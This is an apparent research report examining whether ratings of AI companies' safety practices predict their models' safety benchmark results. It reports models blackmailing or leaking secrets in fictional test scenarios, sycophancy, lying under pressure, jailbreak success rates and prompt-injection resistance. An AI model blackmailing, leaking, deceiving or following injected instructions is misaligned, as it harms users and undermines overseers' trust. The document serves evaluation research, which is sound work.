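xAI shows how loosely the documents and the models can be connected. Its draft framework included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the following month, left the thresholds out. Without independent audits, as the researchers acknowledge, outsiders can't tell a company that keeps its commitments from one that doesn't.

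G42, an Abu Dhabi company, came third. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write its framework. Even if they scored G42 fairly, a framework written with SaferAI's help could easily do well on SaferAI's criteria, and its score would be weak evidence of how safely G42's models behave.

Small differences in these scores don't mean much. Grades in the middle of the scale are 25 percentage points apart, and the researchers concede that the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressed is not always sharp. There are 65 criteria, so moving one of them by 25 points changes the total by about 0.4 points on average. Three such changes would be enough to reverse the order of Meta and Google DeepMind, or of Anthropic and OpenAI.

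### Comparing the scores with model results

Four companies have both a SaferAI score and results in FLI's benchmark tables. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Meta's flagship model has no results in FLI's tables. The table shows how each test ranks the four companies' flagship models, and the rank correlation between each test and SaferAI's scores.

| Test | Order of the models, safest first | rho |
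|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM | Anthropic, OpenAI, then Google and xAI tied | 0.95 |
| CAIS average | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google | 0.80 |
| Agent Red Teaming | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | 0.80 |
| HELM Safety | OpenAI, Anthropic, then Google and xAI tied | 0.74 |
| AIR-Bench | OpenAI, Anthropic, then Google and xAI tied | 0.74 |
| MASK (lying under pressure) | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google | 0.60 |
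| Virology refusals | Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI, Google | 0.40 |

These correlations are strong, but four companies are too few for any correlation to meet the usual one-in-twenty standard for statistical significance. Two unrelated rankings of four companies would match perfectly one time in 24, and would be exactly reversed equally often. The chance of a link that strong in either direction is therefore one in twelve.

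SaferAI ranks these four companies in the same order as FLI's practice scores do, so its ranking doesn't provide a new test of whether ratings predict their behaviour.

Most of the agreement comes from Anthropic and OpenAI doing better than Google and xAI. Newer tests have found the same split. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, measured what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reported that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. If the two models that held were picked at random from the four, there would be a one in six chance that they belonged to SaferAI's top two companies.

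FAR.AI's result makes it more likely that the difference between the two pairs of companies is real and lasting, because three of the four models FAR.AI tested are newer than the ones in FLI's tables. It doesn't make the link with ratings much more certain, because it covers the same four companies, and stronger evidence would require the same pattern to appear in others.

The correlations also depend on how SaferAI weights its four dimensions. Leaving out governance moves OpenAI (33%) ahead of Anthropic (29%). The correlation with Agent Red Teaming then becomes perfect, while the correlation with virology refusals falls from 0.40 to zero. Either weighting is reasonable, since it isn't obvious that an executive risk officer makes a model harder to attack. Someone who tried both could easily report whichever gave the better result.

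The scores for treating risks, the dimension that covers safeguards, are perhaps the most relevant to attacks on models. Their spacing matches that of the Agent Red Teaming results, and their order roughly does too. Anthropic and OpenAI are close together at the top, Google is some way behind, and xAI is far behind with 5%. We would expect this match if commitments to safeguards led to better safeguards. But this is one of many possible pairings of a dimension with a test, and it was chosen after the results were known, so the link is a hypothesis to test on the next round of scores.

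### Adding more companies

The obvious remedy is to add models from SaferAI's other companies. Adding Microsoft, the easiest to include, lowers the correlation for AIR-Bench from 0.74 to 0.41. The *AIR-Bench* page on LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 0.88 for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. That would put Microsoft behind OpenAI and just ahead of Anthropic among the flagships in FLI's table, although SaferAI ranks Microsoft's framework below Google's. Microsoft's score may not be strictly comparable with FLI's numbers, because the testing conditions could differ.

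An older set of grades does not have this problem, because one organisation, the industry benchmarking consortium MLCommons, tested all the models. It examined how chat models respond to ordinary users with malicious or vulnerable intent. In its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, MLCommons graded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE "Very Good", and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro "Good". The correlation between these grades and SaferAI's scores for the four companies is exactly zero.

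That result is fragile too. The models date from 2024, before Anthropic adopted the policy that SaferAI scored, and two adjacent grades are a coarse measure. Google's smaller Gemma 2 9B also got "Very Good", and if it replaces Gemini as Google's model, the correlation drops slightly below zero.

Cohere would be a useful addition because it has the lowest SaferAI score. Kaiyom and colleagues included two of its models, Command-R and Command-R-Plus, in the first version of HELM Safety in 2024. But comparing them with flagships from 2026 would be unfair, since any difference could come from two years of industry-wide progress.

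Another way to get more cases is to include companies without a framework. Z.ai and Mistral promised frameworks at the Seoul summit but had not published any when SaferAI scored companies, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one. Scoring all four at 0% brings the number of companies with benchmark results to eight. The correlation is then 0.74 for the CAIS average, 0.50 for HELM Safety, 0.39 for TrustLLM and 0.12 for AIR-Bench.

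All four figures are lower than those for FLI's practice score, partly because Alibaba and Mistral are both counted as zero, although Alibaba's model does much better on most of the benchmarks. Because half the companies are tied at the bottom, the calculation mostly tests whether companies with a framework have safer models. It is a much weaker test of whether a framework scored 34% is better than one scored 20%.

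A proper test would need current results for all twelve companies under the same conditions. A correlation of about 0.59 would then be statistically significant. Models should vary enough to make this worthwhile. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) found that commercial models' average safety scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2% on a test his own company makes.

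### Where the ratings disagree

Five companies have grades from both the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and SaferAI: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. FLI's Summer 2026 ranking differs from SaferAI's only in the order of Google DeepMind and Meta, so their correlation is 0.9. The correlation is 0.7 for FLI's overall grades from Winter 2025, which is closer in time to the frameworks SaferAI scored, because FLI then ranked Meta below both Google DeepMind and xAI.

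Other ratings also differ most on Google and Meta. AI Lab Watch, a project by researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, rates how well companies are working to avert catastrophic risks from advanced AI. He last updated it in September 2025.

| Rating | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch | 20% | 5% |
| FLI overall, Winter 2025 | C | D |
| FLI Safety Frameworks domain, Winter 2025 | C+ | D+ |
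| FLI overall, Summer 2026 | C | D+ |
| FLI Safety Frameworks domain, Summer 2026 | C | C- |

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rating counts. AI Lab Watch and FLI give credit for safety research and model cards, among other things, which SaferAI ignores. Within the frameworks, Meta makes firmer commitments to monitor its models after release and describes in more detail how a disaster might unfold. Google relies more on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The researchers conclude that the ratings complement each other and don't really conflict.

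This explanation works for AI Lab Watch but only partly for FLI. In Winter 2025, FLI's reviewers placed Google a full letter grade above Meta even in the Safety Frameworks domain, where both organisations judged companies' published frameworks. The reviewers may have valued different features of the documents, or their view of the companies' other work may have influenced them. The gap in that domain had almost closed by Summer 2026, after Meta published a new framework in April.

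Without benchmark scores for Meta, we can't use model results to tell which rating was right. Someone choosing between Google and Meta therefore has little evidence about which rating to trust, even though the choice of rating matters a lot.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, is a different kind of rating because it scores only what companies disclose. In Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, for example, Amazon gets a point for clearly stating how it acquires its training data, such as by web crawling, licensing and human annotation. A company with reckless methods could earn the same point by disclosing them, so a high transparency score is weak evidence of a safe model.

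SaferAI's and FLI's ratings both depend on what companies publish, so some of the agreement between them may reflect how open the companies are.

### Shared evidence

Two ratings that agree normally justify more confidence than one, but only to the extent that their errors are independent. If a laboratory mislabels a blood sample and two doctors use it to diagnose the same patient, the doctors will probably agree and both be wrong.

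Because FLI's Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, FLI's reviewers could easily have missed any commitment that SaferAI's researchers overlooked.

The overlap was even clearer in an earlier edition. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), an evidence sheet from that July, contains percentage scores on criteria that closely match SaferAI's. Anthropic's total is 48% in the evidence sheet and 49% in SaferAI's study, and Meta's is 15% in both. In both sources, Anthropic scores 75% on whether the company has an executive risk officer, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI score 0%.

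AI Lab Watch is not independent either. FLI uses its record of companies' safety research as evidence for the Existential Safety domain, and Stelling and colleagues cite it when describing xAI's missing thresholds. Of the other ratings, the transparency index is the most independent, because FLI does not list it as an input, but it is also the least related to safety.

The shared indicators do not seem to account for all of the agreement. If the Safety Frameworks and Current Harms domains are removed from FLI's Summer 2026 grades, the average of the other four still puts the five companies in the same order, and its correlation with SaferAI's scores is still 0.9. FLI's reviewers based those four grades largely on other things, such as outside testing and whistleblower protection. So companies with detailed frameworks seem to take more of the other precautions FLI looks for.

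With five companies, a correlation of 0.9 or more would occur by chance one time in 24, so even this result is suggestive at best. New ratings tend to cover the same companies. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), researchers at UC Berkeley assessed risk management at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in April 2026. Another rating of those four could show whether assessors agree about them, but even complete agreement would not show that the best-rated companies make the safest models.

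## Whether capability, national rules or open weights explain the link

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three highest practice scores, and they also make the three most capable of the eight flagship models. Choosing a leading model by capability would therefore often have led to the same company as choosing by FLI's grades. This makes capability the most serious rival explanation for the link between ratings and benchmark scores, and eight companies are too few to rule it out. China's content rules probably make the link look weaker than it is. Open weights could explain much of the link on HELM Safety, but less of it on the CAIS tests.

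### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safetywashing* that many safety benchmarks mostly measure capability. If so, a developer can train a larger model, see its "safety" scores rise and advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

They tested the idea on 26 chat models, ranging in size from Qwen 1.5 0.5B to Mixtral 8x22B. They collected each model's results on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the weighted combination of those results on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation and became the capability score. They then adjusted the scale of each safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and calculated its rank correlation with capability.

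| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists them | −0.31 |
| Machiavelli | It behaves less harmfully in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
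| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. By their count, around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. It was hard to tell from a benchmark's description which half it belonged to. Scores on the BBQ questions with no clear answer had a correlation of −0.37 with capability, while scores on the questions that supply the answer had a correlation of 0.77. Google DeepMind had reported results on the second kind as evidence of safety.

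For calibration, the answer depends on the formula used. Calibration error measures the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The Brier score, a common alternative, is the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome. It equals the squared calibration error plus *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of being right at a given level of confidence.

Suppose one model assigns 60% confidence to each answer and is right 60% of the time, while another assigns 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.24 and 0.09. The second model appears better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and a good Brier score, but only 0.20 for calibration error.

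### Later studies

Later work has not found a stable relationship between capability and safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured the knowledge of 21 models with two exams, MMLU and GPQA. More knowledgeable models tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios designed to elicit blackmail or leaks of secrets (correlation −0.44), while resistance to jailbreaks was almost unrelated to knowledge (0.08). Expanding the panel to about 40 models changed these correlations to −0.16 and 0.34, but both changes could be due to chance.

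In this study too, the correlation with capability depended on the scoring rule. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. Models' MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.71 with their accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records they judged to be safe.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared ten leading models in ten languages. Attacks succeeded less often where a model had better general knowledge (correlation −0.47), but the correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average. The models knew slightly more in Spanish than in German, yet attacks in Spanish worked more often (48% against 44%). So knowing more in a language doesn't seem to make a model safer in it. The result doesn't explain why one company's models are safer than another's, because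 subtracting each model's average removes the differences between models.

*PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak correlation between models' readiness to use dangerous capabilities and their rating on Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Claude 4 Sonnet was less inclined to use such capabilities than most models with higher Arena ratings. The Center for AI Safety reported a similar case in late 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on nearly all capability tests but trailed other leading models on safety.

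So strong models are not automatically safe, but capability can still confound a comparison of eight companies if those with strong models also happen to have safe ones.

### Adjusting for capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index covers seven of the eight flagships.

| Company | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
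|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4 to 161.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 154.1 to 157.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 152.5 to 157.1 |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.1 | 150.9 | 149.3 to 152.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen3.6-Max (preview) | 149.3 | 147.9 to 152.2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.2 | 147.5 to 151.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 149.2 | 147.8 to 150.6 |

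The best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the gap between GPT-5.5 and Grok equals roughly eight months of progress. Another set of Epoch AI estimates ranks the seven models in the same order.

Mistral Large 3 has no ECI score, but a rank correlation uses only its position, which is almost certainly last. Mistral's newer Medium 3.5 scores 142.5, nearly seven points below Grok. Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Mistral Large 3* gives Large 3 only 9 points on a different index and rates it below average.

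The practice scores and this capability ranking have a correlation of 0.79. (Meta would come fourth on both lists.) To find out what the ratings add, call the practice score P, the safety score S and capability C. The partial correlation between P and S is

r(PS, adjusted for C) = (r(PS) − r(PC) × r(SC)) / √((1 − r(PC)²)(1 − r(SC)²)).

For the CAIS average, the unadjusted correlation is 0.83, and capability has a correlation of 0.67 with a safer result. That gives

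(0.83 − 0.79 × 0.67) / √((1 − 0.79²)(1 − 0.67²)) ≈ 0.66.

If capability were the only thing connecting ratings with safety, their expected correlation would be 0.79 × 0.67, or 0.53. The actual correlation is higher, and the square root puts the difference back on a scale from −1 to 1. Wang and colleagues do much the same calculation in steps. They rank the models on all three measures, use the capability ranking to predict the other two, and correlate the prediction errors.

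Applying the formula to FLI's benchmark scores and Epoch's order, with exact treatment of ties, gives these results:

| Benchmark | Correlation of capability with a safer result | Correlation of practice score with a safer result, adjusted for capability |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS average | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| HELM Safety | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| TrustLLM | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.66 | −0.51 |
| Agent Red Teaming (seven companies) | 0.96 | 0.81 |
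| Virology | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Miscalibration | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| MASK | 0.69 | −0.42 |
| Machiavelli | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| TextQuests Harm | −0.36 | 0.74 |

After controlling for capability, the link between safety ratings and TrustLLM scores almost disappears, as one would expect for a benchmark that counts factual accuracy. TruthfulQA showed the same pattern in Ren and colleagues' study. On AIR-Bench the sign reverses, so among equally capable companies, the better-rated ones' models would tend to refuse less. The link with HELM Safety shrinks to 0.48, or to 0.43 without the suspect BBQ results. Only the link with the CAIS average keeps most of its strength.

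The Future of Life Institute cites Ren and colleagues for its claim that the CAIS tests have little correlation with capability. But that study covered only one of the six tests, Machiavelli, along with calibration on a different exam. Among these eight flagship models, four of the six tests have a correlation with capability above 0.4. The claim could still be true of AI models in general, since eight is a small sample, but the correlation among these companies is the one that matters for explaining their results.

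Calibration is the most instructive case, since Ren and colleagues found it nearly independent of accuracy. The difficulty of Humanity's Last Exam may explain the contrast. If a model always claims to be 90% sure, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 80 points when it gets 10% of the answers right, and 45 points when it gets 45% right. Knowing more therefore narrows the gap even if the model's confidence stays the same. The effect is much smaller on easier exams, where most answers are right anyway. This could explain why miscalibration follows the practice scores so closely even though no practice that FLI grades has much to do with it.

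Capability is a less convincing explanation for the Agent Red Teaming results, even though it matches the seven companies' order on this test more closely than the practice score does (0.96 against 0.92). In Ren and colleagues' larger sample, more capable models were slightly easier to jailbreak, and Wang and colleagues found little relationship. So capability by itself probably doesn't protect a model. More likely, the companies with the most capable models in 2026 also work hardest on resisting attacks, and their practices could be part of that work.

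### How little eight companies allow

With eight companies and one control variable, a partial correlation has to reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant. The virology result just passes that threshold. The CAIS average falls short, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.94.

xAI has a lot of influence on these results. It ranks fourth on practices and seventh on capability, so it does more than any other company to separate the two rankings, and it does well on several CAIS tests. Without xAI, the adjusted correlation for the CAIS average is 0.29.

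xAI's place on capability is itself doubtful. Epoch AI scored a beta version of Grok 4.3 at 149.2, about three points below the company's earlier Grok 4.20. If the new model were merely as capable as the old one, xAI would rank fourth on capability. The adjusted correlation would then be 0.21 for the CAIS average, 0.30 for virology and 0.11 for miscalibration. The case for the ratings adding information beyond capability would have mostly gone, because of one uncertain measurement.

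The 0.81 for Agent Red Teaming is even less secure. The capability order and the test order are the same except that xAI and DeepSeek swap places. Attacks succeeded 90.1% of the time against xAI's model and 90.9% against DeepSeek's, and the two models are less than a tenth of a point apart on Epoch's index. If either pair of numbers were reversed, the two orders would be identical, leaving no difference for the ratings to explain.

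Adjustment can also make a link look stronger than it is. The correlation between TextQuests Harm and the practice score rises from about 0.15 to 0.74 after adjustment, largely because of xAI's unusually good score. The higher figure is therefore weak evidence that FLI's grades predict which models do needless harm in adventure games.

Wang and colleagues found that small panels of models can be misleading. Two of their safety measures appeared to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

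### National rules

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have not published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute tells them that their ratings largely reflect "the Chinese regulatory environment". It gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law so they could judge these companies in context. In the Current Harms domain, the summary covers privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content.

Content rules could affect the benchmark scores more directly. China requires public chatbots to avoid material the state forbids, so a developer there has to train its models to refuse some requests whether or not it has a safety framework. That training might well make the models refuse requests on other topics too.

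Results on AIR-Bench, which rewards refusals, fit this idea. The three Chinese models averaged 0.86 in May 2026, about the same as the models from the three top-rated companies. Mistral has the same practice score as DeepSeek but isn't subject to Chinese rules at home, and its model scored 0.40. Leaving out the three Chinese companies raises the correlation between practice scores and AIR-Bench scores from 0.3 to 0.87, but with only five companies left, that isn't statistically significant.

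National rules explain the timing less well. China's main rules for generative AI took effect in 2023, but in the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 figures DeepSeek's model scored only 0.48 and Z.ai's 0.55, while Alibaba's scored 0.79. xAI, an American company, improved by about as much as Z.ai over the following six months.

The kinds of request that the models refuse don't suggest censorship either. If censorship explained the refusals, DeepSeek and Z.ai should have stood out on forbidden content in 2025. Both scored lowest on system and operational risks, such as cyberattacks, and higher on content, but so did xAI's and Meta's models. By May 2026 the two Chinese companies had improved most on system and operational risks, where Z.ai's score rose from 0.29 to 0.94. This suggests a general change in post-training more than it suggests content rules, but the evidence is weak because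 those scores had the most room to rise and the earlier tests used different models (a smaller one in Z.ai's case).

Content rules can't have created the link between ratings and scores, however large their effect, because they would raise the refusal scores of companies with poor ratings and make the link look weaker than it is. They also don't seem to extend to the more dangerous topics, since the Chinese models answered nearly all the virology questions that experts think a model should refuse.

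American and European rules may affect companies' ratings more than their models' behavior, because a law that requires a document can raise a company's rating without changing its models. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. If Chinese law mainly affects what models refuse and Western law mainly affects what companies publish, a comparison between countries mixes two different effects. Location doesn't guarantee a good rating, however, since Mistral comes from the EU, which has some of the strictest AI rules, and got the lowest overall grade.

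Most governments probably have little influence on results such as resistance to attack. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed the published arrangements of 24 countries and found that most countries were stronger on institutions than on technical evaluation. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy AI systems.

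### Open weights

DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai release the weights of their leading models, and nothing stops users from removing the safeguards. The other five companies keep those weights private, though Alibaba releases the weights of its lesser models. The three open companies have the three lowest practice scores and the three lowest HELM Safety scores, so the practice score might predict HELM Safety only because it separates open companies from closed ones.

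Among the five closed companies, practice scores have a correlation of −0.15 with HELM Safety and 0.70 with the CAIS average. This suggests that openness explains much of the link with HELM Safety and less of the link with the CAIS average. With only five companies, however, a single one can decide the result, as Alibaba again does on HELM Safety with its low rating and excellent score.

Openness could matter in a few ways. A company that releases its model's weights can't monitor most of the model's use or fix copies already in circulation, so it benefits less from a bug bounty. It also has less reason to build filters around the model. A benchmark that tests a closed model through the company's own service may include some of those filters, which would make the model itself look safer than it is.

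Open models can still refuse as often as closed ones. In FLI's November 2025 figures, Alibaba's open model had a higher AIR-Bench score than Google's closed one. Z.ai's open model had the highest score in May 2026.

Whether openness is a confounder is also debatable. Releasing a powerful model without protection against tampering is a decision about safety, and FLI grades it under Current Harms. Adjusting for openness would remove part of what a good rating should capture.

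### Size, money and disclosure

No measure of resources is available on the same basis for all eight companies, but adjusting for capability already accounts for some of the influence of resources. Training compute is expensive, and Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between compute and capability among models before their chat training.

Company size alone doesn't explain the ratings. Google, Meta and Alibaba are all very large, but their overall grades are C, D+ and D-. Anthropic is much smaller than Google and has the best grade. Z.ai answered FLI's survey and the far larger Alibaba didn't, so disclosure is at least partly a choice.

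Larger companies usually have more to disclose, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. If publishing more raised a company's rating and did nothing else, it would add noise and weaken the link with benchmark scores. It could produce a false link only if the companies that publish more also had safer models for an unrelated reason, such as a bigger budget for post-training, and the available data can't rule that out.

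### When adjustment removes a real effect

Adjusting for capability may also hide a real effect of safety policies. Suppose a company hires hundreds of experts to grade its model's answers during post-training, and they reward correct answers and refusals of dangerous requests. Their grading makes the model both more capable and safer. If the company hired so many experts because of its safety policies, then the policies improved safety, but adjusting for capability would remove much of their effect. Ren and colleagues note that training a model to do what people prefer can make it avoid hazardous behaviour and can also make it more capable, because people prefer intelligent assistants.

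An adjustment can also remove too little. Wang and colleagues point out that MMLU and GPQA measure static knowledge, not planning or tool use. Epoch's index is broader but still imperfect, and the part of capability it misses stays in the adjusted correlation and looks like an effect of the ratings.

The adjusted figure is still the right one for a school choosing a chatbot, whatever determines a model's capability and safety, but the evidence is too weak to show whether the ratings add anything. For a regulator asking what would happen if more companies adopted the practices, the unadjusted correlation could overstate the effect and the adjusted one could understate it.

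## What tests of many developers' models show about differences between companies

A safety rating gives every model from a company the same grade, so it can predict behaviour only if models from the same company resemble each other. On most behaviours researchers have tested, they do, even when the comparison is between equally capable models. But models from the same company also differ considerably, which limits how well even a perfect company rating could predict behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI usually place near the top in both the tests and the ratings, although Anthropic's models have been among the worst on a few behaviours. For other companies, the test results match the ratings less closely.

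### Shared strengths and weaknesses

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, tested 26 models from 14 organisations, drawing on a collection of 57 sets of safety questions. They found that models from the same company had more similar strengths and weaknesses than models from different companies. They suspected the reason was training data, since models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini probably learn from similar data and differ mainly in size.

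Two models could show the same pattern, such as handling plain requests better than jailbreaks, while one of them fails far more often on both. For a company's rating to predict how safely its models behave, those models also have to be about equally safe.

The developer seems to matter less on tests of knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured how often 15 models chose the same answers to legal questions. Strong models agreed with each other regardless of developer, and Claude Opus agreed more with Gemini than with Claude Sonnet. That makes sense, because the right answer to a legal question doesn't depend on the developer, whereas each developer decides what its own models should refuse.

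### The developer effect at equal capability

Wang and colleagues made the most complete study of differences between developers. Their expanded panel had 41 models from 12 organisations, and 40 of the models have results on both of two tests. In the first test, a model makes 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak secrets. In the second, it receives 50 forbidden requests with each of three published jailbreaks.

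Models with similar scores on knowledge exams behaved very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of its decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70%, and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

To separate the company's influence from that of capability, the researchers used prediction errors, as in their other adjustments. Here the error is how much safer or less safe a model is than its capability would suggest. They then calculated how much of the variation in these errors differences between companies account for.

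In an invented example, six models from three companies are ranked 1 to 6, and each company's two models finish next to each other. The companies' average ranks are therefore 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5. The squared distances of the six ranks from the overall average of 3.5 add up to 17.5. If every model had its company's average rank, the total would be 16. So 16/17.5, or about 91%, of the variation lies between companies.

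Part of any such share is luck. With *k* companies and *n* models, handing out the company names at random gives an average share of

(*k* − 1) / (*n* − 1),

which is 40% in the example.

Seven companies had at least three models each in the panel, 33 in total. Differences between these companies accounted for 51% of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks and 67% of the variation in resisting jailbreaks. Assigning company names to models at random would give about 19%. Wang and colleagues report an effect size, epsilon squared, that corrects for the share expected by chance. It is around 0 when company names are no more informative than random ones, and 1 when all the variation lies between companies. It was 0.34 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for resisting jailbreaks.

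No single company accounts for these results. Leaving out one company at a time gives figures of 0.27 to 0.39 for blackmail and leaks, and 0.41 to 0.69 for jailbreaks. Without Anthropic, whose models scored near the maximum, the figures are 0.27 for blackmail and leaks and 0.54 for jailbreaks.

The researchers warn that "none of this is causal". Some of the apparent developer effect could still reflect differences in capability that their two knowledge exams miss. The sample included only three to eight models per company, and at some companies the models' scores hardly varied. The researchers also decline to give a significance level, because the usual method shuffles company names among the models. That makes sense only if the names are interchangeable, and they judged that the names were not.

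The results within companies are some evidence against capability as the main explanation for the differences between companies. More capable models tended to resist jailbreaks better at Anthropic (a correlation of 0.67), at OpenAI (0.64) and among Alibaba's Qwen models (0.80), but worse at Google, Meta and Mistral (−0.40 each). If capability alone made models safer, the correlation should be positive at every company. However, each correlation is based on only four to eight models, so any one of them could be due to chance.

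How closely a company's models resemble each other also depends on the behaviour tested. InjecAgent, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues ran on an earlier panel, measures whether an agent resists instructions hidden in the material it reads. Six OpenAI models resisted 87% to 94% of these attacks, while three of Meta's Llama models resisted 31% to 35%. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks when asked. Safety scores on it ranged from 0.31 to 0.77 among OpenAI's models and from 0.39 to 0.89 among Meta's, so knowing which of the two companies made a model would have helped a buyer very little in predicting its score.

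These effect sizes limit how well a company rating can predict a model's scores, because the rating can't explain differences between models with the same grade. If 34% of the variation lies between companies, even a rating that matched the companies' averages perfectly would correlate with individual models' scores at only about √0.34, or 0.58. For jailbreaks, the maximum is √0.57, or 0.75. A more realistic rating, which correlated at 0.7 with the companies' averages, would reach about 0.41 in the first case and 0.53 for jailbreaks.

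The correlation of 0.92 between practice scores and Agent Red Teaming is well above these ceilings. It covers only seven models, so its size may be partly luck. A company's flagship models may also resemble each other more than its small and old models do, which would raise the ceiling for a comparison of flagships alone.

### A stable order of companies

*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) tested 18 models from six developers on more ordinary conduct than blackmail and jailbreaks. Each model completed short passages by choosing one of five options, which ranged from one extreme of a behaviour to the other. On 14 of the 18 measures, one extreme was clearly bad. Five of those 14 cover kinds of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Others include overconfidence and false balance, which means treating a weak position as equal to a strong one.

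Five developers have results on all 14 measures. Their average ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.64 for Anthropic, 2.29 for OpenAI, 2.79 for Mistral, 3.79 for Google and 4.50 for Meta. Anthropic came first or second on 13 of the 14 measures, and Meta came last on 10.

Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.527 here. With *m* rankings, the average rank correlation between any two of them is

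(*m*W − 1) / (*m* − 1),

so two of these measures typically have a correlation of about 0.49.

The 14 measures overlap, which could exaggerate the agreement. Five are about sycophancy, and false balance appears twice, once with its scale reversed. Dropping the sycophancy measures and the duplicate leaves eight, and W falls only to 0.46. The order stays the same, except that OpenAI and Mistral tie for second.

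Bosnjakovic found no stable ranking of companies on questions without a right answer, such as how favourably a model views existing institutions, and concluded that companies differ more consistently in quality than in ideology. This contrast is weaker than it sounds because the ideology comparison used only three measures, too few for even a W of 0.527 to be significant.

On most measures, models from the same company varied about as much as the companies' averages did. For example, Meta's last place is due in large part to one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. On false balance, Meta's larger Llama 3.3 70B did better than all three of Anthropic's models, yet Meta's average was the worst of any company. Without the small model, Meta would move up from fifth to third on that measure.

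Anthropic's models were much more uniform than Meta's. On four measures for which Bosnjakovic gives results by model, the gap between Anthropic's best and worst models was 0.05 to 0.22 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.51 to 1.19 for Meta. Knowing who developed a model therefore predicts its behavior well for Claude models but poorly for Llama models. Safety ratings don't show this difference because they give each company one grade with no margin of error.

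The choice of models also affects how the companies rank. Google's entries were mostly its smaller Flash models, while Anthropic's included a flagship. Nobody has checked whether the test's scores predict behaviour elsewhere, either. Bosnjakovic describes a company's typical behaviour as "a prior rather than a substitute for measurement", which seems about right, since it is a reasonable first guess about a model that nobody has tested yet.

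### The 20-model policy test

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) gives the full results of the test whose scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. The test covered models from ten companies. Each prompt was designed to make a model break one of ten policies, on topics such as self-harm, fraud and copyright. Contreras dropped the prompts that the AI judge had scored inconsistently, which left 226. A human rater agreed with the judge on 93% of a sample of answers.

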